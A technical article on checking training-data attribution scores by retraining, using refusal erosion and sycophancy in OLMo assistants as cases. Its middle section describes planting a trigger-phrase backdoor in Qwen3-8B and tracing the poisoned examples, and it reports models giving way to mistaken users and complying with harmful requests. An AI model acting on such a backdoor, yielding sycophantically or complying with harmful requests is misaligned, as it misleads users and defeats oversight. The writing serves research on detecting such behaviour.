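# Testing by retraining whether attributed post-training examples cause refusal, sycophancy and other assistant behaviors

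## What an attribution score claims and how retraining tests it

Training data attribution estimates how much each example in a model's training data strengthened or weakened a given behavior. The estimate for each example is called its attribution score. In chat assistants, the behaviors studied include refusal of harmful requests and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the facts. These behaviors depend heavily on post-training, the later and much shorter part of training that turns a model able to continue text into an assistant. Because post-training is short, researchers can repeat it without some of the examples and check whether the behavior changes as the scores predict.

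A change in OLMo 2 7B, an openly released model with seven billion parameters, shows why someone would want to trace a behavior to training examples. Before preference tuning, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, it refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. After preference tuning, it still refused the plain request but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the user added "no more than 50 words". *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes the case. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri scored all of the roughly 378,000 training pairs against the change in behavior. In the highest-scoring pairs, the prompt was crude or harmful, the preferred response complied and the rejected response declined.

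A list like that is persuasive, but it remains a prediction that the model would have gone on refusing if it had been trained without these pairs. Reading the pairs more closely cannot confirm the prediction, and neither can agreement with a second attribution method. Xiao and Aranguri tested this prediction by deleting the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs and repeating preference tuning from the same starting point. The rate of harmful responses fell by 63%.

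### The score as a prediction

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, write the quantity behind every attribution score as a difference between two models:

$$I(q,k)=\mathbb{E}\left[B(q;\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}})-B(q;\theta_{\mathcal D})\right]$$

Here $q$ is a test prompt and $B$ is a numerical measure of the behavior on that prompt. $\theta_{\mathcal D}$ are the parameters of the model trained on the whole dataset $\mathcal D$, and $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ are the parameters that training would have produced if example $k$ had been changed, such as by removing it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over randomness in training and evaluation. If the change is removal, a negative value means the behavior weakens without the example, so the example had supported it. Many methods flip the sign so that a high score means the example supported the behavior.

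Without the second run, a method has to estimate $\theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}$ or its effect. The estimate may be inaccurate, or it may be accurate but for a different quantity. Li and colleagues separated these two problems using a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough for them to compute the true effects. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra training step on each, and again by the effect of giving each a tiny extra weight and then re-optimizing the whole model. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated, although neither contained any meaningful error. A method can therefore do poorly in a retraining test because it accurately estimates a different effect from the one the test measures.

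Removing one training pair out of hundreds of thousands changes the model's behavior too little to measure, so in practice researchers remove many pairs at once, retrain, and compare the result with the prediction from the pairs' combined scores. This also tests the assumption that the effects of single examples add up, which the scores alone don't establish.

### The two kinds of tuning

Supervised tuning (SFT) trains a pretrained model to imitate example responses. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

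$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to response $y$ after prompt $x$. Lowering the loss makes the example responses more probable.

Preference tuning starts from pairs. The older procedure fitted a separate reward model to people's preferences and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced both steps with one loss, and their method (DPO) is now the usual one:

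$$\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)]\big),\qquad \Delta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training reduces its average over the dataset. The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The difference $\Delta(y)$ is how much training has raised or lowered the log-probability of a response relative to that copy. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

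At the first step the model equals its reference, so both differences are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected one by 5, the argument of $\sigma$ becomes 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. The gradient of the loss also includes a weight for each pair, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as how wrongly the model still orders the two responses. In this example the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.27.

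A DPO example trains the model on the difference between two responses, so the chosen response alone is not enough to judge its effect. The strength of that effect also depends on what the model has already learned from other pairs, so an attribution score computed at one point in training may not hold at another.

### The methods under test

Gradient-based methods compare the direction in which a training example moves the model's parameters with the direction that would strengthen the behavior. In the simplest version, the score is the inner product of the two. TracIn adds up these products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. LESS, designed for choosing instruction data, is similar but adjusts the gradients for the optimizer and compresses them to a few thousand numbers. To apply LESS to DPO, Goodfire's researchers trained a small set of add-on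 weights on 5% of the pairs, then compared each pair's gradient with the gradients of 150 pairs that displayed the harmful behavior. TRAK also compresses gradients by random projection, and it averages its estimates over several trained models.

Influence functions belong to the same family but take account of how the rest of the data would pull the parameters back. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the standard form:

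$$\frac{d\phi}{dw_m}=-\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta^*)^{\top}\,\mathbf{H}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^*,z_m)$$

The left side is the rate at which behavior $\phi$ changes as example $z_m$ gains weight in training. The right side combines the gradient of the behavior, the inverse of $\mathbf H$ and the gradient of the example's loss $\ell$. $\mathbf H$ contains the second derivatives of the total training loss. For a model with seven billion parameters, $\mathbf H$ would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, so researchers approximate it, most often with EK-FAC, which builds a compact approximation layer by layer. The formula also assumes that $\theta^*$ is a minimum of the loss, but a tuning run of one or two passes through the data usually stops before reaching one.

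Activation-based methods use the numbers a network computes internally as it reads a text. In the OLMo 2 case, Goodfire's researchers averaged these activations over each response, then subtracted the old, refusing response's average from the new, compliant one's. They averaged this difference over 150 prompts to get their probe. For every training pair, they computed a matching vector, chosen minus rejected, and scored the pair by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the probe. The calculation contains no model of training. Even so, Li and colleagues prove that plain similarity between features equals the exact effect of one training step on a linear layer over frozen features. A similarity score is therefore also a prediction about a training run, though that run is very different from DPO.

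The remaining approach is to have a language model read each example and grade it. Goodfire's researchers had GPT-5-mini rate the toxicity of both responses in a pair from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by the difference. Paulo and colleagues used WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, for the same purpose. These grades don't depend on which model is being trained. This is a limitation because Paulo and colleagues found that the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes, and that influence scores worked best on the model that produced them.

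### Resemblance, detection and effect

Papers on attribution report whether an example resembles the behavior, whether a method finds examples that someone planted, and whether removing the examples changes the behavior. These results are easy to confuse.

Resemblance is the easiest to establish, since a person or a judge model only has to read the examples, but it is a weak guide to effect. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of harmful career advice. The model then gave harmful answers to about 45% of a set of test questions, many of them unrelated to careers. Deleting a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate, and deleting the fifth that WildGuard graded most harmful made no significant difference. Deleting the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the rate to about 40%. A behavior can also increase when no training examples appear to resemble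 it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, searched OLMo 3's preference data for cases of an assistant giving in to a mistaken user and found none, yet sycophancy more than doubled during that stage of training.

Tests with planted examples are useful because the right answer is known. In a small test described in *Usable XAI* (2024), researchers had a fine-tuned model continue the opening of a training text, mixed that text with 99 others, and counted how often EK-FAC ranked it near the top. This measures detection, but a method can be better at detecting examples without being better at finding those that affect the model's behavior. In a further experiment, Paulo and colleagues trained a model on half good and half bad advice and tested how well each method picked out the bad half. WildGuard did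 so almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance that a random bad example ranks above a random good one) of 0.9998, against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet when they filtered the data by each ranking and retrained, using EK-FAC changed the model's misbehavior at least as much as using WildGuard did.

The influence formula defines the score as the difference between two models, one trained with the examples and one trained without them. Only repeating the training run without the examples can show whether removing them changes the behavior.

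### Why post-training allows the test

Repeating pretraining to test an attribution score is seldom feasible. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 47 days of pretraining on as many as 1,024 GPUs and about nine days of post-training, including trial runs. By contrast, a single DPO run on the 7B model fits on eight GPUs. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, called attribution methods that need retraining "not feasible" for language models, but they were referring to methods that compute scores from many training runs. Checking finished scores can require far fewer runs.

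Post-training also proceeds in stages, with a saved model between them. If a behavior is absent after SFT and present after DPO, the DPO stage brought it out, though pretraining may still have supplied the ability. The search then narrows from billions of pretraining documents to a few hundred thousand preference pairs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which first applied EK-FAC influence scores to large language models, studied only pretrained models. It warns that its scores explain how a model became able to give a response, rather than why the finished assistant gave that response instead of another.

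Outsiders can run the test only if the developer has published the stage's starting checkpoint, the exact data, the training code, and settings such as the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and $\beta$. Most developers of open models release little beyond the final weights. Blank and colleagues say this is why their study covers only the OLMo and Tülu families, both from the Allen Institute for AI.

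Tülu 3 starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 and is trained with SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model writes its own answers and is rewarded when a program confirms them. OLMo 2 follows the same recipe on the institute's own base model. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) describe an SFT set of 939,104 prompts for the 7B and 13B models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*. For the preference data, they collected responses from a pool of 20 models and had GPT-4o rate them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They used the best-rated response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. GPT-4o did not rate harmlessness, which may be why compliant answers to harmful requests were chosen.

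OLMo 3 Instruct keeps the three stages, with 2,152,112 prompts for SFT and 259,922 for DPO. About half of its preference pairs compare a response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, with one from a very small model of the same family. A GPT judge selected most of the other pairs. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the public checkpoints from each stage of all three pipelines and identifies each checkpoint by a hash of its files.

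Precision about the data and starting checkpoint is useful because small mismatches are easy to introduce. Walsh and colleagues count 366.7 thousand preference prompts for OLMo 2 7B and 377.7 thousand for the 13B model, while Goodfire gives 378 thousand pairs for its 7B runs. *WildTrace* (2026) reran all three stages of OLMo 3 7B from the public data. It began SFT from the base model, whereas Ettinger and colleagues had begun from a model already tuned for step-by-step reasoning. In their comparison, that choice raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8. The *WildTrace* DPO run did start from the released SFT checkpoint.

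Even a faithful rerun will not reproduce the released model exactly. Ettinger and colleagues trained many DPO candidates and chose the final one partly by trying them out in conversation. A run with examples removed should therefore be compared with a fresh run on the full data, the baseline Goodfire's researchers used.

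## Defining the behavior, the change to the data and the run to be repeated

An accurate attribution score can still fail a retraining test if the two answer different questions. Li and colleagues trace such mismatches to three choices that the influence formula leaves open. The behavior $B$ is the number whose change someone wants to explain. The intervention $\mathcal P$ is what they do to a training example, such as removing it or giving it extra weight. The training process $\mathcal T$ turns the altered data into a new model. Together the three form a specification $\mathcal S$, in which $\mathcal T$ and the intervention $\mathcal P_k$ on example $k$ produce the formula's counterfactual parameters:

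$$ \theta_k^{\mathrm{cf}}\sim\mathcal T(\mathcal D,\theta_{\mathcal D},\mathcal P_k),\qquad \mathcal S=(B,\mathcal P,\mathcal T)$$

An example's influence is defined only under a particular $\mathcal S$. Li and colleagues use "specification mismatch" for cases where two methods estimate influence under different specifications, and "approximation error" for the gap between a method's estimate and the exact value under its own specification. Better computation reduces only approximation error. The table gives their classification of common methods, with the usual removal test for an assistant behavior added in the bottom row.

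| | Behavior $B$ | Intervention $\mathcal P$ | Training process $\mathcal T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature similarity | Output of a linear layer | Add an artificial loss | One step |
| Gradient similarity | Loss on a test prompt | Add weight | One step |
| TracIn | Loss on a test prompt | Add weight | Sum over checkpoints |
| Influence functions | Loss on a test prompt | Add a tiny weight | Re-optimize nearby |
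| Removal test | Behavior rate | Delete a group | Repeat the tuning stage |

The removal test differs from every method in all three columns.

### How far exact rankings can disagree

Li and colleagues measured the mismatch on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images. They used a logistic regression with a single best solution. For each of 1,000 test images, they ranked 1,000 training images by influence, changed one part of the specification at a time, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

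Changing the behavior from the loss to the logit, the model's raw output for a class, lowered τ to 0.41. Changing it to the margin between that logit and its strongest competitor gave 0.75. When the intervention changed from removing an image to giving it extra weight, τ was 0.98 for a tiny weight and 0.77 for a large one. For the training process, the rankings from one step and five steps agreed closely (τ = 0.96), but the rankings described earlier, from one step and full re-optimization, had a τ of 0.04. In a small neural network trained on photographs, removal and extra weight also gave unrelated rankings. That network has no single best solution, so its reference values are local estimates.

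Li and colleagues prove that if one measure of a behavior always rises when another does, both rank the training examples identically for a given prompt. This result helps little with refusal or sycophancy, because a behavior rate averages over many prompts, and averaging can change the ranking.

They also held the specification fixed to isolate approximation error. When the behavior was the loss or the margin, ranking examples by the usual linear estimate of the training step's effect matched ranking them by the true effect less and less as the step grew. The agreement stayed high for the logit, which is a linear function of the parameters in this model.

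### A planted backdoor in a language model

The same choices matter in a model of ordinary size. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 school science questions from the ScienceQA dataset, each with an explanation followed by an answer letter. They planted a conditional backdoor in 500 of them by pairing a wrong answer letter with a prompt that contained both a context phrase ("Review Set") and a trigger phrase ("calibration protocol"). Another 500 had the trigger in a different context and kept the right answer. After training, the model gave the planted wrong answer on 80.9% of new prompts with both phrases and stayed about 94% accurate on the controls.

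They then measured how well each method ranked the poisoned examples above the rest, mainly using AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.1 here. TracIn scored 0.481 when the behavior was defined as the loss on the whole response, 0.872 when it was the logit of the answer letter, and 0.104 when it was the loss on the explanation alone. A poisoned response differs from a clean one only in its final letter, so averaging the loss over every word dilutes the effect of that letter.

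Deleting the 500 examples that TracIn scored highest with the answer logit, then retraining with the same seed and settings, reduced the attack's success rate to 5.3%. Deleting all 500 poisoned examples reduced it to 5.0%, and deleting 500 examples at random left it at 80.9%. The TracIn deletion left about 80 poisoned examples in the data, evidently too few to install the backdoor. When TracIn used the response loss instead, the success rate after deletion and retraining averaged 56% and varied widely between runs.

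The test prompt and the target answer are part of the behavior too. TracIn's AUPRC fell to 0.308 when Li and colleagues kept the answer logit but left the trigger out of the test prompts, and to 0.061 when they kept the trigger but scored the correct answer instead of the planted one. In the refusal case, likewise, OLMo 2 7B's new compliance appeared only when the prompt included a word limit, so test prompts without one would not have shown the change.

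No single measure was best in every case. In a companion experiment, some responses had wrong answers and others had explanations copied from other questions. The AUPRC for finding the wrong answers was between 0.64 and 0.94 with the answer logit and margin, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 with the explanation loss. The explanation loss worked better for finding the mismatched explanations. Some methods performed poorly even with a suitable measure. With the answer logit, TRAK and LESS reached only 0.19 and 0.18 on the backdoor, and removing their top examples left attack success at about 81%.

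### Stand-ins for refusal and sycophancy

The answer logit worked because the backdoor shows up in one letter. Refusing a request and giving in to a mistaken user can each take many forms, so a researcher checks for them by sampling a response and having a person or a judge model read it. A slight change in the parameters usually leaves the verdict unchanged and occasionally flips it, so the verdict has no useful gradient. Gradient-based methods therefore score training examples against a differentiable proxy.

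The simplest stand-in for a behavior is the loss on one chosen response, such as "I can't help with that." Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, object that no single response captures a trait like sycophancy, and that scoring against one favors training examples with similar wording. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* raises a related problem in choosing instruction data, which is that lowering the loss is not the same as improving the result that matters, such as whether generated code passes its tests. Both that paper and *ROSE*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, select data by reward.

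A margin compares two responses to the same prompt:

$$m(\theta)=\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{refuse}}\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{comply}}\mid x)$$

Much of what the two responses share, such as the topic and the language, cancels out in the margin. The margin suits DPO, whose loss contrasts two responses in the same way. But it depends on two particular texts, and if the model would rarely write either, a change in the margin is weak evidence about what it will write. The margin is stronger evidence in a multiple-choice test of sycophancy, where the two responses can be the right letter and a wrong one.

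Judge-weighted gradients avoid choosing the text in advance. Although a verdict on one response has no gradient, the average verdict over everything the model might write does. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, describe the recipe: sample several responses to a prompt, have a judge grade each for the behavior, and weight their gradients by the grades. Paulo and colleagues did this with ten responses per prompt, first subtracting the prompt's average grade:

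$$g(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $r_i$ is the grade of response $y_i$ and $\bar r$ is the average grade. Responses that show more of the behavior than average are weighted with the opposite sign from those that show less, so features common to all the responses, such as being in English, largely cancel.

The subtraction works less well when a behavior is nearly universal or nearly absent. If all ten responses to a prompt get the same grade, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing. With yes-or-no grades, this would happen about 60% of the time for a prompt like the one on which OLMo 2 complied in 95 of 100 attempts. Taking more samples helps, as does using prompts on which the model is less consistent.

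Kowal and colleagues instead use $\langle v,a_\ell(x)\rangle$, the strength of a concept vector $v$ in the model's activations at layer $\ell$, as a stand-in for the behavior, and put its gradient into the usual influence formula. They tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half made up of harmful or faulty examples, then removing highly ranked examples and retraining. Removing the examples their method ranked highly changed a judge's rating of how "evil" the model was more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions, and their method used almost the same amount of compute.

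A direction's name does not guarantee that it matches the behavior under test. Blank and colleagues found an example while choosing a system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. Telling OLMo 3's SFT model that it yields to social pressure raised the rate at which it abandoned correct answers from 22.6% to 38.6%. Telling it that it was "extremely sycophantic" and always agreed with the user raised the rate by only 0.8 points. A direction built from responses to the second instruction might have captured flattery rather than the tendency to abandon correct answers.

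### Building the behavior rate

A stand-in is needed only to compute the scores. After retraining nobody needs a gradient, so the test can measure the behavior itself:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(x_j,y_{ji}),\qquad y_{ji}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x_j)$$

There are $m$ test prompts with $n$ sampled responses each, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the behavior and 0 otherwise.

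The test prompts should be different from those used for scoring. Otherwise a method can do well by finding examples that affect those prompts, without finding what drives the behavior in general. Paulo and colleagues checked for this by computing scores from half of their prompts and testing on all of them, and got the same result. Because half of the test prompts had still gone into the scores, their comparison across three kinds of question (everyday advice, the model's worldview, and safety) was a more demanding check. Scores from one kind transferred reasonably well to the others.

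Before the runs begin, the rubric has to specify how to score borderline cases. For refusal, these include responses that decline but then give the information, responses that comply with a warning, and incoherent responses. Paulo and colleagues had Qwen3 32B rate each response from 0 (totally misaligned with human values) to 9, and counted anything below 3 as misaligned. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of a second judge, GPT-4.1-mini, and moving the threshold slightly did not change their conclusions.

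Responses that the judge cannot grade also need a rule. Blank and colleagues calculated sycophancy as a share of the answers they could read. For a model trained with one alternative to DPO, they could not find an answer letter in 49% of its replies to a challenge, so its sycophancy rate of 44.5% covers only about half of those replies. Removing data can damage a model in the same way, so a fall in the rate means little if the share of unreadable replies has risen.

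Sampling settings affect which changes the rate can detect. At temperature 0 the model always produces its most probable next token, so if its chance of switching to a wrong letter rises from 10% to 40%, it still keeps the right one and the rate does not change. Sampling at a higher temperature would reveal the change but add noise. Paulo and colleagues sampled 10 responses to each of 44 prompts. For a rate near 45%, the standard error from sampling 440 responses is up to 2.4 points. The rate fell five points when they removed the most influential fifth of the data, a drop that would be hard to establish from one pair of runs. They averaged 12 runs for each condition.

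### A sycophancy test with no room to rise

Blank and colleagues measure sycophancy in two turns. The model first answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. The user then objects, and the model counts as sycophantic if it switches from the right answer to a wrong one. They test each of eleven objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately.", on the same 1,000 questions, with the model at temperature 0.

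All 49 models in the study had answered all of these questions correctly. Each model therefore started with a right answer it could abandon, which keeps differences in knowledge out of the comparison. Only 1,032 of MMLU's 14,042 test questions met this condition, so the questions are unusually easy. The rate may be different on questions where the model is less sure.

The eleven objections do not suggest another answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six that name a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?", and the results for OLMo 3 7B were very different:

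| Checkpoint | 11 objections naming no option | 6 objections naming a wrong option | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 96.7% | 54.6% |
| After RLVR | 33.0% | 94.5% | 54.7% |

When the user names a wrong option, the SFT model already gives way almost every time, so the rate could have risen by at most 2.5 points. It fell slightly. A researcher who used only those six objections would have concluded that preference tuning did not increase sycophancy, and so would have had nothing to trace. Averaging all 17 objections shrinks the rise from 19 points to 12. Blank and colleagues consider the difference between the two sets unimportant because they base their conclusions on comparisons between models, and the models rank in mostly the same order on both sets. However, the SFT and DPO checkpoints rank in opposite orders on the two sets.

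The eleven objections also vary widely in effect. One never changed the answer of either the SFT model or the DPO model, so it is as uninformative as a prompt at the ceiling. Another raised the rate from 10.3% to 59.5%.

Before scoring any data, it therefore makes sense to run the test on the checkpoints from immediately before and after the training stage. The gap between their results, here 19 points, is the increase to be explained, and a fall after removing data is easiest to interpret as a share of that increase. Anyone who picks the prompts with the largest gaps should measure the gap again with new questions, since some of those prompts will have ranked highest by chance.

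### Choosing what to remove and where to restart

Retraining tests usually delete data, but the unit deleted can vary. In DPO it is normally a pair, since removing only the rejected response would leave the loss undefined. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses is also possible, but it tests a different effect because it trains the model toward the opposite preference, while deletion only removes the pair's influence. Quirke and colleagues filtered individual tokens in a biosecurity experiment, fine-tuning a model on hazardous material and then filtering out the 10% of tokens with the highest scores. The model's loss on the biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they filtered tokens at random.

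The natural place to restart is the checkpoint saved just before the stage whose data has changed. Blank and colleagues restart OLMo 3's preference tuning from the SFT model and make one pass through the data with the original settings. DPO also uses the SFT model as its reference model, so removing SFT examples changes both the model that preference tuning starts from and the one it is compared against.

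Restarting partway through a stage requires the optimizer's state as well as the model's parameters, because common optimizers keep running averages of past gradients and use them in later steps. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) resumes its retraining runs from a stored optimizer state and keeps the data in the same order, because the scores it tests predict changes to that particular run. Most attribution methods predict an average over many possible runs, so testing them calls for varying the data order and initialization. When the order is fixed, deleting an example changes every subsequent batch if later examples move up to fill the gap. Setting the example's weight to zero instead leaves the other batches unchanged.

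If the number of passes over the data is fixed, deleting examples also reduces the number of training steps. Paulo and colleagues trained on 5,900 examples in batches of 16, or about 369 steps, and removing a fifth of the examples leaves 295. When they repeated some of the remaining examples to restore the missing steps, the results hardly changed. Repeating examples mattered much more when they kept only 1% of the data. One pass over so few examples produced little misalignment, but repeating the most influential 1% for the full number of steps recovered most of the misalignment produced by the full dataset.

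The last decision is whether to rerun the stages after DPO. Stopping after DPO takes less compute and shows the effect of the preference data more directly, but users interact with the model produced by the final stage. Stopping early seems reasonable for sycophancy in OLMo 3, since the rate rose only from 31.6% to 33.0% during reinforcement learning in the original run. However, a model trained on filtered data could respond differently to reinforcement learning.

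### Why removal is harder to define in reinforcement learning

SFT and DPO use a fixed dataset, so deleting an example has a clear meaning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the responses it learns from, so removing one changes the next update and therefore the responses the model writes afterward. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between data and model. It rules out retraining because it would take too much compute, and scores examples only within a single round of training.

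*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines removal across rounds as taking one use of one sample out of one batch, then replaying the remaining training while the model generates new data. The removal affects the result through the later parameter updates (the optimization effect) and through the changed data (the sampling effect). In a simulated moon-landing task, some samples looked harmful within their own round but improved the final result.

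The sampling effect may be small. In two simulated walking tasks, Liu and colleagues compared the predicted and measured effects of removing random subsets. In one task, the rank correlation was 0.191 without the sampling effect and 0.192 with it. In the other, it was 0.218 either way. Those tests covered only two consecutive rounds of training and did not involve language models. For language models, *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) scores generated responses by comparing gradients, in order to avoid retraining. A researcher who wants to retrain can remove prompts instead of responses, because a stage such as RLVR uses a fixed list of prompts but generates the responses during training. Retraining then measures the effect of training on a prompt, including every response the model would have written to it.

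## Seeds, controls and the cost of the runs

Two training runs on identical data produce different models. The random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights, and GPU arithmetic can vary slightly even when the seed is the same. A gap of a few points between a model trained on filtered data and one trained on all the data may therefore come from this variation rather than the filter. Evaluation adds more noise, because the measured rate of a behavior depends on the choice of prompts, the sampled responses and the judge's verdicts.

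Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much of this variation comes from training. They took 75 pretrained models with one billion parameters each, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 data mixtures. They put every model through the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples, and measured how often the 150 resulting models failed to refuse disguised harmful requests. The pretraining mixture accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32%, and the order of the post-training examples for 19% (interval 11% to 37%).

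Using a single model's rate to estimate the average for its mixture gave a standard error of 3.44 points. The variation due to post-training order works out to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Only this variation adds noise to a removal test, since all the runs start from the same checkpoint. But a removal that works on one checkpoint may have a different effect on another, even one pretrained on the same data.

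### Why more responses cannot replace more runs

Suppose a researcher trains $K$ models on the same data and samples $n$ responses from each to the same $m$ prompts. The variance of the average behavior rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar R)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2}{Kmn}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{sample}}^2$ is the average variance of one verdict. Sampling more responses shrinks only the second term.

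With 440 responses per model, the sampling error is up to 2.4 points. If $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is 3 points, the total error for one model is 3.8 points. Taking 1,760 responses from that model lowers the error only to 3.2, and no number of responses can bring it below 3. Taking the same 1,760 responses from four models, 440 from each, lowers it to 1.9.

A large evaluation can therefore give false confidence. When comparing the OLMo 2 checkpoints, Goodfire sampled 100 responses to each of 120 prompts, or 12,000 per model, which puts the sampling error below half a point. A gap of 1.3 points between two models would pass a significance test that accounts only for this error, even though two training runs on identical data would often differ by more than 1.3 points.

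Using the same prompts for every model keeps differences in prompt difficulty out of the comparison. But if the conclusion is meant to apply to other prompts, the prompts are also a sample, and more training runs do not reduce the uncertainty from using few prompts.

Collecting more responses does not correct a judge's consistent errors. In the study by Chang and colleagues, the WildGuard classifier put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, but an audit of its labels lowered the estimate to 27.8% because the classifier had missed many refusals. If it missed the same share of refusals in every model, a true change of 5 points in the refusal rate would be measured as about 3.3 points.

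### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose that runs on identical data differ with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 3 points, including evaluation noise, and that the researcher wants to detect a drop $\delta$ of 5 points. The usual targets are a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80% chance of detecting a real one, which is called the power. For two groups of runs, or arms, the normal approximation gives the number per arm:

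$$n\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(z_{0.975}+z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 9\times(1.96+0.84)^2}{25}\approx 5.7$$

This rounds up to six runs on the full data and six on the filtered data. If the deleted examples had no effect, a single run of each would still show a drop of at least 5 points about one time in eight.

The approximation treats $\sigma$ as known, but the researcher has to estimate it from the same few runs. A t-test allows for this, and its power is only about 74% with six runs per arm and just above 80% with seven. Halving $\delta$ to 2.5 points raises the approximate requirement to 23 runs per arm. With 12 runs per condition, as in the tests by Paulo and colleagues, the smallest detectable drop would be about 3.4 points.

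Sharing seeds can reduce the number of runs. Each seed is used for one run on the full data and one on the filtered data, and the analysis uses the difference between them. If the paired results have correlation $\rho$, the variance of that difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, because effects the seed has on both runs cancel out. The table shows the total number of runs for the same 5-point drop.

| Design | Correlation within pairs | Total runs, normal approximation | Total runs, t-test |
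|---|---|---|---|
| Separate seeds | none | 12 | 14 |
| Shared seeds | 0 | 12 | 16 |
| Shared seeds | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Shared seeds | 0.8 | 4 | 8 |

Sharing seeds slightly reduces the test's power if the paired runs are uncorrelated, because a paired test has fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The correlation is hard to guess in advance, because deleting many examples changes most of the batches, and two runs that start out alike can diverge. A few pilot pairs give a rough estimate of both $\sigma$ and $\rho$.

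### Controls

Extra runs can make us more certain that a difference in behavior is real, but they don't show what caused it. Deleting high-scoring examples also shrinks the dataset, usually shortens training, and may damage the model. Each control below rules out one alternative explanation.

| Control | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Rerun on unmodified data | The local code or hardware differs from the developer's |
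| Random removal of equal size | Any loss of data weakens the behavior |
| Removal of the lowest-scored examples | Removing unusual examples of any kind weakens the behavior |
| Equal number of training steps | The model trained for less time |
| Checks of general ability | The model has become worse at everything |

Comparing a result with random removal can change how we interpret it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, Rosser and Lee described a planted control that mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. Deleting half of the data by EK-FAC score reduced this to 12.2%, and deleting half at random reduced it to 13.9%. The difference between the two reductions is about one standard error for 800 responses per model, before counting any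 seed noise.

Each random-removal run should delete a different random set, so that the baseline does not depend on one lucky or unlucky draw. Matching the random sets to the top-scored set on length and source, as well as number of examples, makes the control stricter, because top-scored examples may be longer than average or come mostly from one source.

Removing the lowest-scored examples tests whether they work against the behavior. If they do, retraining without them should strengthen it. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested an influence-function method of the same name, which compresses the stored gradients, on GPT2-small, a 124-million-parameter model they trained on about 233,000 blocks of Wikipedia text. For each of ten test passages, they deleted the highest- or lowest-scored blocks, retrained with three shared seeds, and measured perplexity, which is higher when the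 model predicts a passage less well. Deleting the top 10% raised perplexity by 7.9, and deleting the bottom 10% lowered it by 2.7.
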